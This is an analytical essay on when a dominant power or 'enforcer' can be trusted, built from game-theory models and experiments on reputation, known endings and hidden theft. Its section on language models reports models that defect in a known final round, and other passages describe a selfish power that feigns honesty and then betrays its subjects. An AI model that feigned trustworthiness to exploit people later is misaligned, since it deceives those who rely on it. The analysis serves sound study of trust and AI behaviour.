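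Suppose, for example, that an enforcer gets 90 per cent of convoys safely to their destination if it guards them and 50 per cent if it doesn't. Its subjects can't tell why a convoy failed to arrive. At first they think it equally likely that the enforcer always guards convoys or never does, so they expect 70 per cent to arrive. If the first convoy is lost, they expect only 57 per cent. But if 18 of the first 20 have arrived, they expect 89.97 per cent, and one more loss lowers that figure only to 89.87. By then the enforcer can neglect a convoy, or quietly rob it, with almost no damage to its reputation. Subjects who understand this cannot believe that it will always guard them.

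Competition prevents this in Hörner's model because customers consider whether a firm is better than its rivals, not only whether it is good. In the equilibria he studies, they leave a firm after a single bad result, since other firms have never produced one. Because a bad result loses a firm all its customers instead of slightly disappointing them, firms that are able to work hard always do. This is harsh on honest firms, which go out of business as soon as they have bad luck.

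The subjects of a single power cannot make the same threat, because nobody with a cleaner record is available. After 20 convoys they also have good reason to think well of it. Holmström's problem does not arise when the power seizes property openly, because nobody mistakes that for bad luck, so hidden theft is the greater danger.

*Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton 2003) finds that competition can also remove a firm's reason to be honest. Suppose a good product costs 10 to make and a poor one costs 6, customers discover the difference only after buying, and they never return to a firm that has cheated them. A firm then saves 4 on each customer by cheating. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a steady number of customers, it stays honest only if it can charge at least 10.44, because at lower prices its future profits are worth less today than the 4 it would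 save.

If one firm lowers its price to 10.20 for a single period, its promise of good quality remains believable, because it still saves only 4 per customer by cheating and still expects to charge 10.44 later. The price cut is profitable if the firm can keep the customers it wins. But every other firm can do the same, so the price of 10.44 does not last, and Kranton shows that an equilibrium with good products may not exist. She suggests that guilds and professional associations may have kept quality high by limiting competition.

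Having no rivals can strengthen the restraint. If several protectors competed for communities by cutting taxes, each might earn so little from an honest reputation that robbing a rich community would be worth more. A sole protector, like a monopolist, can keep its taxes high enough to make an honest reputation worth keeping.

Bar-Isaac's *Imperfect competition and commitment* (2004) combines the two arguments. Competition lowers what a firm earns with a good reputation, which weakens its incentive to be honest, but it also lowers what the firm earns with a bad one, which strengthens that incentive. Kranton's model leaves out the second effect by assuming that a firm caught cheating earns nothing afterwards, with or without competitors. That assumption does not fit an enforcer that can still tax people who distrust it.

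Bar-Isaac's formulas show that the balance can change as the number of competitors grows. Suppose a firm can make a product of quality 1 at a cost of 0.1 per unit or one of quality 0.8 at no cost. Its competitors always make the better product, and customers care only about quality and price.

| Number of competitors | Lowest δ at which the firm stays honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.59 |
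| 20 | 0.80 |

This firm is slightly easier to trust with two competitors than as a monopolist, but much harder to trust with 20. A monopolist still loses about a fifth of its profit when customers distrust it, so monopoly is not the worst case here. If it lost almost nothing, the value in the first row would be close to 1.

Competitors can matter even when nobody's record is at stake. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, considers a single round of trade at a fixed price, in which buyers get only a rough impression of quality before they choose. If there is one seller, buyers must sometimes refuse to buy, because a seller sure of their custom would cut quality. With more sellers, each has less to gain from cutting quality, since a worse product is less likely to make the best impression. Buyers can then be less suspicious, and more trade happens. People who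 depend on one supplier therefore have to turn down some good offers to keep it honest, which hurts both sides.

### Experiments with and without competitors

Laboratory experiments let researchers add competitors while keeping the rest of the situation much the same. In *Competition fosters trust*, Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012) used a game in which one player, the trustor, decides whether to rely on another, the trustee, who can then reward that trust or exploit it. They varied what trustors knew about trustees and whether trustees had to compete. They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trust that the players achieved.

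| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Anonymous trustees | Little trust, and efficiency of about one twelfth |
| Trustees whom trustors could identify | Efficiency four times as high, about one third |
| Trustors could also see every trustee's full history | No further improvement |
| Competition between trustees, with minimal information | Almost no trust problem left |

The second and third conditions are closest to a single power whose conduct everyone can observe. Reputation helped a great deal in those conditions, but about two thirds of the possible gains were still lost, and publishing the complete record did not recover them. A trustee in a laboratory cannot tax people who refuse to trust it, as an enforcer can, so the experiment is probably too optimistic about enforcers.

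In a later paper, *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, Huck, Lünser and Tyran compared monopolies with markets of several sellers, where prices were either fixed or set by the sellers. Buyers gained from having several sellers in both cases, but efficiency fell when sellers competed on price, because buyers paid too little attention to reputation. Kranton reaches the same conclusion in a different way, since her customers are fully rational.

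Huck, Ruchala and Tyran found that regulating the price helped. They set it below what a monopolist would charge but above the price that emerged when several sellers competed. Efficiency rose by 50 per cent in monopolies, while the volume of trade and the quality of the goods were highest in regulated markets with several sellers. The best results therefore came from combining competition with a price that protected sellers' profits. Buyers and sellers relied on an outsider to set that price, and no outsider could do that for a power without peers.

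### When a dominant power would want to bind itself

The closest modern comparison is a country that controls something others can hardly do without. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model such a country, a hegemon, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their main example is the system of financial services centred on the United States, which becomes more useful as more countries join it. The hegemon can threaten to cut a country off unless it makes payments or political concessions. It can demand at most what the country would lose by leaving.

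Other countries foresee these demands and act first. They can subsidise their own payment system and restrict the use of the hegemon's. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely. This protects them all from coercion, but they lose the advantages of a shared system, and the hegemon loses its leverage. All of them would have been better off with neither coercion nor defences against it.

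If the hegemon could commit itself to demanding less, for example through an international organisation, other countries would stay in its system. They would keep part of the gains from trade, and the hegemon would end up with more power than if it had made no commitment. Clayton and colleagues therefore see multilateral rules as serving the hegemon's own interest, even when they constrain only the hegemon.

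A dominant power can gain from restraining itself, which gives it a motive to promise restraint but doesn't make the promise believable. Other countries have to commit first, and once they depend on the hegemon's system, it will be tempted to raise its demands. In the model, an international organisation might hold the hegemon to its word. A power without peers would have to rely on its subjects' future reactions to make its promise believable, so the basic condition applies again.

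Their reactions depend on how good an alternative they can build. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon's power grows disproportionately as its control approaches 100 per cent. Suppose that, in a standard production function of the kind they use, the elasticity of substitution is 3, so that a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of the hegemon's services makes customers cut their relative use of them by 3 per cent. A country that bought 85 per cent of its financial services from the hegemon would pay 2.6 times as much for the same level of service without it, and one that bought 95 per cent would pay 4.5 times as much. They estimate that the US-led coalition often supplies more than 80 or 90 per cent of such services to the countries it might target.

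A small alternative to an enforcer's economy protects people much better than its size suggests. Communities that kept some of their own farms, workshops and means of payment could withdraw from that economy without severe hardship, so an enforcer that wanted them to take part would have a reason to limit its demands. A hegemon can't simply forbid foreign countries to build a payment system, because it can't pass laws for them, but an enforcer can forbid its own subjects to build one. The less those subjects can do without the enforcer's economy, the less the enforcer gains by promising restraint.

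## What happens when the power can see the last round coming?

An enforcer that needs its subjects' trust today may be able to foresee when it no longer will. In the running example, it earns 10 a round while its subjects trust it, 60 in a round when it robs a leaver, and 4 a round once they distrust it. If everyone knows that round 100 is the last, the enforcer earns 60 instead of 10 by robbing in that round and loses nothing later, so backward induction rules out trust in every round.

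The enforcer suffers from this as well. It collects 400 over the hundred rounds, before discounting, when mutual trust would have brought it 1,000.

Trust breaks down in round 1 because the subjects can work out what will happen in round 100, not because the enforcer is impatient. Suppose that the subjects never looked ahead and trusted the enforcer until its first robbery. In round 99 it could rob at once, for a payoff of 60 + 4δ, or wait one more round, for 10 + 60δ, where δ is its discount factor. Waiting is better for the enforcer if δ is at least 0.893, the same threshold as in an endless game. A patient enforcer would therefore keep its word 99 times and rob only the last leaver.

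A punishment from outside still works when the end is known. Eaton and colleagues consider a loan that falls due once, after which the world ends. If a defaulter suffers a penalty P and the interest rate is i, lenders can safely lend up to P / (1 + i). If lenders can only threaten to refuse later loans, they can lend nothing, even if the world lasts a hundred periods before it ends. Nobody above the enforcer can penalize it, so a known end matters far more to its subjects than to creditors who can go to court.

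### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten published the best-known example of this reasoning in 1978. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells his example, in which a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, one possible competitor decides whether to open a shop, knowing everything that happened in the earlier towns.

| What happens in a town | The chain earns | The competitor earns |
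|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The competitor enters and the chain tolerates it | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The chain seems better off fighting the first few competitors to frighten off the rest. If it fights price wars against the first seven and the next nine stay out, it has earned 45 by the sixteenth town, more than the 40 it would earn by tolerating all 20.

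But in the twentieth town a price war would cost the chain 2 and deter nobody, so the last competitor can enter safely whatever has happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town would then deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In theory, every competitor enters and the chain tolerates them all. Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence more plausible than this conclusion.

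The chain wants a reputation for being fierce, and the enforcer wants one for being honest. Both would give up profit now to influence people who come later, and both fail because the last of those people cannot be influenced.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* mentions another Nash equilibrium, in which the chain would always fight entry with a price war, and competitors stay out because they expect one. But this equilibrium depends on a threat the chain would not want to carry out, so game theorists usually reject it. They require a plan to be worth following from every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach.

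The usual way to resolve the paradox is to assume that competitors are unsure of the chain's true payoffs. Reputation is then their belief about which type of chain they face. Trockel instead keeps the payoffs known and changes the order of moves, so that the chain chooses its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered. Planning to fight doesn't reduce the chain's payoff if the competitor stays out, so each town now has a second equilibrium, in which the chain plans to fight and the competitor stays out.

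Trockel admits that this second equilibrium is not very plausible in a single town, but he thinks it becomes plausible with repetition. After seven price wars, the eighth competitor must decide whether to trust a proof that the chain will tolerate it or the seven cases in which the chain fought. Subjects who had watched an enforcer let 50 communities go might likewise trust the record over the proof, and they would be right to as long as the enforcer expected them to.

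### An end at an unknown date

An ending at an unknown date only lowers the enforcer's effective discount factor, to δ(1 − p) if the game has a chance p of stopping in each period. If δ is 0.99, the running example requires

0.99(1 − p) ≥ 0.893,

and the enforcer stays honest at any ending risk up to about 9.8 per cent a period. The limit depends heavily on what it gains by robbery and on how well it can live without trust.

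| Earnings in a period of robbery | Earnings per period once distrusted | Highest ending risk per period at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 15.8 per cent |
| 60 | 4 | 9.8 per cent |
| 60 | 8 | 2.9 per cent |
| 120 | 4 | 4.2 per cent |
| 600 | 4 | 0.007 per cent |

If the game has a 9.8 per cent chance of ending in each period, it lasts about ten periods on average. So subjects can trust an enforcer that expects to need them for only about ten more periods but doesn't know which will be the last, while they can't trust one that knows it will need them for exactly a hundred.

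This works only if the game has no known deadline. If everyone knows that the game might stop at any time but will stop by round 100, then round 100 is the last round if they reach it, and trust unravels backward from there.

A risk of the game ending that is certain to rise can have the same effect. Suppose everyone knows that this risk will be 1 per cent a period for fifty periods and 15 per cent from then on. From period 51 the enforcer's effective discount factor is 0.84, which is too low to keep it honest, so the subjects will stop trusting it. The enforcer therefore has no future trust to protect in period 50, so the subjects won't trust it then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period back to the first, even though the game may go on for a long time. If the rise could come in any period, with a small, constant probability, it would count as a random ending and trust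 could survive.

The enforcer may also learn of the end before its subjects do. Suppose each period has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, and only the enforcer can recognise the last period when it arrives. It will rob whoever is leaving in that period and nobody earlier. Each leaver then has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, and the enforcer's spotless record does not reduce that risk. Subjects might accept it, but they could not tell from the enforcer's behaviour that the last period had come until it was too late.

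### Known endings that leave some trust

Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that players can cooperate even when they know which round is the last. This requires a single-round game with several equilibria, some better for the players than others. With enough rounds, the players can then come close to almost any outcome the folk theorem allows in an endless game.

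Mistrust is the running example's only equilibrium in a single round. But suppose the enforcer and its subjects can also share a payment system, which earns the enforcer another 30 a period if it maintains the system and they use it. Taking part is worthwhile for each side only if the other does too. If both take part or both neglect the system, neither can do better by changing course alone.

The subjects can now plan to use the system in the last two rounds if the enforcer has robbed nobody, and to abandon it otherwise. An enforcer with a δ of 0.99 that robbed a leaver in round 98 would gain 50 but lose 30 in each of the next two rounds, a loss worth 59 in round 98. It therefore keeps its word in that round, and it has even more to lose in earlier rounds. The promise now fails only in rounds 99 and 100, instead of in all hundred rounds.

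The enforcer's subjects would have to give up a useful payment system to punish a robbery that was already over. Both sides would gain by forgetting about the robbery, which is the objection Kletzer and Wright raised against permanent exclusion from credit. The threat to stop using the system also disappears if the enforcer can order its subjects to use it.

Jacques Crémer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) deals with organisations that last longer than their members. Suppose ten officials run the enforcer. Each serves ten periods, and one retires every period. An official who works honestly loses 5 in effort, and each of the ten, himself included, gains 1. He loses more than he gains from his own work, so he will not do it in his last period.

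The others may still work if they expect their successors to do the same. When nine work and the retiring official does not, each of the nine gets 4 a period after his own costs, and the retiring official gets 9. If anyone shirks before his last period, everybody stops working for good. An official who shirks early gains 4 at once but loses all his later payoffs, including the 9 in his final period. He will keep working if his discount factor is at least about one half.

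Each official knows exactly when he will leave, but the organisation has no last round. The nine who will still be in office next period have a reason to stop a retiring colleague from robbing a convoy, because the subjects would distrust them afterwards.

Eaton and colleagues make a similar point about lenders. An individual lender will die and may not bother to punish a defaulter, but a bank can last indefinitely, and its owners will punish defaulters if its shares would otherwise become worthless. If punishment is expensive, the shares have to be worth more than the punishment costs, so the bank must profit by charging more on loans than it pays on deposits.

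Neither arrangement helps if the whole organisation will stop needing trust on a known date. Crémer's officials would then all face the same last round, whatever their ages.

### The last to leave

A community that leaves for good also creates a last round, because it has no further dealings with the enforcer to break off. If a medieval city cheated a merchant, he could at least stay away the following year. The departed community's safety depends on how many others remain and how much the enforcer values their trust.

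Suppose that each remaining community's trust is worth 0.6 units a period to the enforcer, that δ is 0.9, and that robbing a leaver gains the enforcer 50 units. If ten communities remain after the departure, the enforcer would lose 54 units through their distrust, so it lets the leaver go. If only nine remain, it would lose 48.6, so it robs the leaver.

With eleven communities, the first to leave seems safe, but the remaining ten can see that the next to leave would lose everything. If this makes them hold back their work and savings, the enforcer has no trust to protect even when the first community leaves, so it robs that one too. A right to leave is therefore safe only if enough people will stay whatever happens, or if new communities replace those that leave.

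Expecting an exodus could also make communities rush to leave. Eaton and colleagues describe similar panics among lenders, who would all be better off if none withdrew their money, but once some begin to withdraw, the others do better to withdraw before the rest. They note that a clear order of priority among creditors prevents such runs. Communities could also agree on an order of departure, but that would only settle which of them left last, when no others remained.

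### Leaving in small steps

A community could reduce the temptation by moving its property a little at a time. Suppose the property is worth 50 to the enforcer and the community ships it in ten convoys worth 5 each. If the enforcer can reach only the convoy in port, it earns 15 in a period of robbery instead of 60. Under the basic condition, the minimum discount factor at which it stays honest falls from 0.893 to 0.45.

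Splitting the shipment helps only if the property still to be shipped is beyond the enforcer's reach. Buried silver might be out of reach, and so might skills that people can refuse to use. But if all ten cargoes are in a warehouse the enforcer controls, it can take everything at the first step.

The calculation also depends on other subjects who would punish a robbery. If none remain, the enforcer needs a reason to let even the final convoy through. Suppose it collects a toll of 0.5 from each convoy that passes, seizing a convoy takes effort worth 1, and the community would send nothing more after a seizure.

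The last convoy can then carry 1.5, because the enforcer gains 0.5 whether it seizes the cargo or collects the toll. The convoy before it can carry 2, because the enforcer would also lose the last toll by seizing it. The limit rises by 0.5 with each earlier convoy, reaching 6 for the first. Within these limits, the enforcer does no better by seizing any convoy than by collecting the tolls, even though everyone knows which convoy is last. Ignoring discounting, the ten convoys can carry 37.5 of the community's 50, and 5 of that goes in tolls.

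The plan works only because seizing a convoy costs the power something. If seizure cost nothing, the last convoy could carry only 0.5, and the toll would take all of it. The community would have no reason to send that convoy, so the ninth would become the last, and the same reasoning would rule out each earlier convoy, back to the first. Seizure is likely to cost little for a power with overwhelming force.

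*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same method to great powers. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

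No court could enforce such a split, so the two powers might grow in step and retaliate against small breaches. This can work only if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both are patient. Arms control treaties have followed a similar logic. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defensive weapons so that both sides would stay vulnerable and have less to gain by cheating.

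Forethought argues that damage to a country's reputation no longer matters once the country can win a decisive lead by breaking an agreement. A power without peers already has such a lead. Small steps may therefore help rivals restrain one another before one becomes dominant, but they help the dominant power's subjects much less afterwards.

### How people and rulers respond to an ending

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared known and random endings in an experiment with 390 students in Los Angeles. They played prisoner's dilemmas, in which each of two players earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. Some pairs played exactly four rounds. Others rolled a die after each round, with a three in four chance of playing another, so their games also lasted four rounds on average. The table shows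 how often the students cooperated once they had some practice.

| Round | Random ending | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 2 | 41 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 3 | 39 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 4 | 35 per cent | 11 per cent |

In the known last round, the students cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. They also cooperated less in the first round of a four-round game, perhaps because some of them were looking ahead. But a third of them still cooperated in that round, even though backward induction implies nobody should.

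Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs in games that had an even chance of continuing after each round, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.5. The basic condition for cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second, so cooperation should be possible only under the second. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds under the first set and 19 per cent under the second. This fits the theory well, but most pairs failed to cooperate when they could have sustained it.

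The students had only partial foresight, and earlier experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether people eventually learn to defect from the first round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed the choices of 340 people in five of those experiments and reported a new one. Average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in shorter ones.

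They found the same process behind both patterns. People gradually learn to cooperate as long as the other player does, until some late round, and then to cheat. At first this reduces cheating in the early rounds. Once most players have learned it, each tries to cheat slightly before the other, and the first betrayal comes earlier from game to game. This shift is so slow that, in simulations based on the players' behaviour, some cooperation may survive even after a lot of practice.

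Longer games also produced more cooperation at the start. Embrey and colleagues attribute this mostly to the greater value of cooperation in a longer game. When they changed the length but kept that value the same, first-round cooperation hardly changed. Many researchers had assumed the cause was that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds.

An enforcer's subjects would live through only one ending, so they could not learn from repeated endings as practised players can. Inexperienced players often switch between cooperating and cheating. If the subjects did the same, their trust would be inconsistent from the start, and the enforcer would have less of it to protect. Communities that left early would then be less safe than the behaviour of practised players suggests.

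Real rulers seldom know their last day in office, but some can expect to rule longer than others. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer, Stephen Knack and Mancur Olson argued that an autocrat respects property because he wants to tax what it will produce later, so he should respect it more the longer he expects to rule. They found that property and contract rights were more secure under autocrats who had been in power longer.

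However, the years a ruler has already spent in power are a poor measure of the years he still expects, especially if he is old. A ruler may also last longer because he respects property. The same research found that property was secure in long-established democracies, whose leaders often serve short terms. It attributes this to the law and individual rights that free elections also require. Where courts can bind the government, how long its leader expects to stay in power matters much less, but no such courts bind a power without peers.

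### How language models respond

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put several language models in tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and told them the chance that a match would end after each round. With the tournaments' payoffs, the basic condition allows cooperation when that chance is 50 per cent or less. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

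| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 85 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 77 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 2 per cent | 96 per cent |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Successful players also multiplied from one phase to the next, so in the last tournament Gemini met more and more players that cheated, which may account for some of the fall in its cooperation.

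Other models have responded more to the mention of future rounds than to their likelihood. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six models. In the original experiment, people's cooperation rate was 9 per cent when there was no chance of another round, 27 per cent when the chance was one half, and 38 per cent when it was three quarters. The models' average was 33 per cent when there was no chance of another round and 38 per cent in the other two cases.

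A zero chance of continuing means that the game has only one round. When Zheng and colleagues told the models directly that there was only one round, the models cooperated just 16 per cent of the time, half as often as when the prompt gave a zero chance of continuing. *CoopEval* (2026) likewise found that models' cooperation in repeated games barely changed as the chance of continuing rose from 0.7 to 0.9. If an enforcer were this insensitive to the chance of continuing, the thresholds in the tables above would be of little use for predicting its behaviour.

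A known last round has a clearer effect on some models. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a model that had been holding back its output for mutual benefit chose the most profitable output for itself in the final round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models in games that they knew would last ten rounds:

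| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 to 100 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 per cent | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3 per cent | below 3 per cent |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated in more than half of its games in round 9 but in none of them in round 10. A patient enforcer would behave this way towards subjects who did not look ahead, and they would have seen no sign of it in the first nine rounds.

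Claude's behaviour is harder to interpret. It may value cooperation for its own sake, as its references to fairness in the last round suggest, or it may simply not apply backward induction to these choices. Affonso could not rule out the second explanation. An enforcer that cooperated because it did not apply backward induction might stop once somebody explained the argument to it.

Researchers can also mistake a hidden ending for a known one. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated about nine times in ten through the fifteenth and last round. The first version treated this as a departure from backward induction. The corrected version points out that nobody had told the models when the game would end, so they had no known last round to reason back from.

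A model's conduct is also a poor guide to how its successors will behave. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 to 57 per cent between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. If an enforcer's developers replaced it with a newer version under the same name, its subjects could find that it behaves differently in the last round.

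## Can doubt about the power's character replace a shared future?

A known last round destroys trust only if everybody is certain that the enforcer acts from calculated self-interest. Suppose its subjects think there is one chance in a thousand that it would never rob anyone, whatever it stood to gain. A selfish enforcer can then profit by imitating an honest one, because a single robbery would reveal that it is selfish. Reputation here is the subjects' belief about which kind of enforcer they face, and it can keep a selfish enforcer honest for most of the game even when everyone knows which round is the last.

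### One chance in a thousand

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added this kind of doubt to Selten's chain-store game by supposing that the chain may enjoy price wars. Suppose a newcomer would gain as much if the chain tolerated it as it would lose if the chain fought, so it stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. If newcomers see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain enjoys fighting, they stay out until about ten towns remain, whether the game began with 20 towns or 20,000. A companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), likewise found that a costly price war against an early entrant can pay because it deters others.

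The same method works for honesty. Leaving out discounting for now, suppose subjects in the hundred-round version of the running example trust the enforcer if they think they have at least an even chance of being safe. Otherwise they hold back and leave it nothing to rob.

A selfish enforcer robs in round 100, the last, so subjects trust it only if they think it at least 50 per cent likely to be honest. In round 99 a belief of 25 per cent is enough, because a selfish enforcer then keeps its word just often enough to make the overall chance of safety one half. An honest enforcer always keeps its word, so seeing the enforcer do so doubles the subjects' belief that it is honest to 50 per cent. The required belief halves with each earlier round. With ten rounds left it is 1 in 1,024, just below the subjects' initial belief of 1 in 1,000.

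The table shows what happens for as long as the subjects trust the enforcer and it has robbed nobody.

| Round | Subjects' belief that it is honest | Chance that a selfish enforcer keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 90 | 0.1 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 91 | 0.1 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 92 | 0.2 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 95 | 1.6 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 98 | 12.5 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 99 | 25 per cent | 33 per cent |
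| 100 | 50 per cent | 0 |

Near the end, the selfish enforcer has to be unpredictable. If everyone knew that it would rob in round 95, keeping its word in that round would convince the subjects that it was honest, and they would trust it completely, so it would rather wait and rob them later. If everyone knew that it would not rob until round 100, the subjects would learn nothing from its earlier good conduct, and they would reach the last round still 99.9 per cent sure that it was about to rob them.

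Because of this small doubt, a selfish enforcer can expect to collect 996 units over the hundred rounds, compared with 400 if everyone is certain that it is selfish.

The power still has to be patient. It imitates an honest enforcer only if its discount factor (δ) is at least 0.893, the threshold in the basic condition. Similarly, Kreps and Wilson found that a very impatient chain store gives in to the first newcomer. Doubt about the power's character removes the damage that a known ending does, but it cannot make trust valuable to an enforcer that earns as much without being trusted.

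The figure of ten rounds also depends on subjects accepting even odds. People about to ship everything they own would probably want better odds. The next table shows how many rounds must remain for subjects to trust the enforcer.

| Chance of safety that subjects require | Honest with a chance of 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 per cent | 22 | 66 | 132 |
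| 99 per cent | 230 | 688 | 1,375 |

Subjects who require 90 per cent safety, and who start out believing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the enforcer is honest, would trust it fully in only the first 35 of the hundred rounds. Those who require 99 per cent safety would not trust it even in the first round unless they thought it at least 37 per cent likely to be honest. A tiny chance of honesty is therefore enough for small, routine dealings, but people with a lot to lose need much more confidence in the enforcer's character.

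Nobody has to believe that the enforcer might be honest. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that a reputation can survive even if every player knows the truth, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. A selfish enforcer might then keep its word because it wrongly thinks some people still believe it could be honest.

### What a patient player can count on

In an endless game, permanent mistrust is one possible equilibrium, as Mailath's example of the firm showed. Opponents' doubt about what type of player they face can rule it out. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) consider one lasting player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees everything that happened before. The lasting player has a fixed course of action that it would most like to be able to commit to. If the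 opponents think there is any chance that it is a type that always acts that way, then in every Nash equilibrium a patient player earns almost as much as if it could commit.

Mailath and Samuelson explain the result with the same firm. It earns nothing, instead of 2, if it works hard while customers buy the cheap product. Customers buy the cheap product only if they think the firm is at least as likely to slack as to work. If the firm works hard anyway, it surprises them, and their belief that it always works hard at least doubles. If that belief starts at 1 in 1,000, it takes at most nine such surprises to pass one half.

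If the firm always works hard, it will therefore have at most nine bad periods. In the worst case they all come at the start, and its average payoff is 2δ⁹. That is 1.83 if δ is 0.99 and 1.98 if δ is 0.999. If there were no doubt about the firm's character, its payoff could be as low as 1. When δ is 0.9, the doubt guarantees only 0.77, which doesn't improve on that minimum.

This guarantee is for the firm, not for its customers. It shows what the firm could earn by always working hard, but a firm that earns at least as much in some other way is still free to cheat sometimes.

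The argument also requires people to see good conduct while they still distrust the player. If an enforcer's subjects are so afraid that no community tries to leave, the enforcer has no chance to surprise them by letting one go. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) adds that the players' own actions may end the game for good before a reputation has time to form. For example, a currency attack may topple a central bank that is still trying to prove its resolve.

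### Why a reputation fades when people cannot see clearly

An enforcer that secretly robs a convoy can blame pirates or the weather, whereas robbing it openly would reveal the enforcer's type at once. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that when others cannot be sure what a player did, they still eventually learn the type of a player with a false reputation, unless the behaviour it imitates is something it would choose in a single round anyway.

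Like Holmström's monopolist, a player with a secure reputation can cheat occasionally and lose almost nothing. But if it keeps cheating, its results gradually diverge from an honest player's, and people notice.

Subjects may take a long time to notice that their enforcer is robbing them. Suppose 90 per cent of convoys arrive safely under an honest enforcer, and a selfish one secretly seizes one convoy in ten, so that 81 per cent arrive. If the subjects begin 99 per cent sure that their enforcer is honest, it takes about 250 convoys on average before they are 99 per cent sure that it is selfish, and by then it has robbed about 25.

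The result is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's bound, which concerns a patient player's expected payoff over the whole game, measured from its start. The early years can be so profitable that losing the reputation later barely reduces that payoff. The loss still matters a great deal to people living in those later years, so subjects of an enforcer that might last for centuries would have reason to care when in its rule they were born.

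### Governments that change character

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last if something keeps renewing the doubt, such as a chance that the player's type will change. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan 2006) studies a government whose character may change without anyone noticing. Each year households decide whether to produce. A trustworthy government always charges the same tax, while an opportunistic one can charge that tax or confiscate everything.

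If the government's character never changed, a sufficiently patient opportunist would imitate a trustworthy government forever. Phelan finds that this is no longer an equilibrium if there is any chance of change, however small. If every opportunist behaved well, households would trust any government, even one that had just robbed them, so an opportunist would lose no trust by robbing them. But opportunists cannot always rob either, because a single year of good conduct would then win a government complete trust. An opportunist therefore confiscates unpredictably at first, and trust builds slowly until betraying it is most profitable.

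The following figures are calculated from Phelan's formulas. Goods are worth 10 and cost 4 to make, the tax is 20 per cent, the government's discount factor is 0.95, and its character has a 1 per cent chance of changing each year in either direction.

| Years since the last confiscation | Belief that the government is trustworthy | Households that produce | Chance that an opportunist confiscates |
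|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per cent | 24 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 1 | 3 per cent | 45 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 2 | 7 per cent | 62 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 3 | 14 per cent | 77 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 4 | 29 per cent | 89 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 5 | 58 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

Only a trustworthy government gets through the last of these years without confiscating, so from then on households are 99 per cent sure that the government is trustworthy. If its character later changes, the new opportunist inherits that trust and confiscates everything in its first year, before households can see any sign of the change in its record.

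Phelan's result assumes that households respond only to their current estimate of the government's character. That leaves out trigger strategies, which could still deter an opportunist.

*Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) applies the idea to government debt. An opportunistic government borrows just as an honest one would and reveals itself only by defaulting, which it does at random times. After a default, if the government keeps paying, its bond price and its debt both rise until it reaches what Amador and Phelan call its graduation date. After that date, further payments do not improve its reputation. This fits the interest rates of 1872, when recent defaulters paid far more than governments that had defaulted longer ago.

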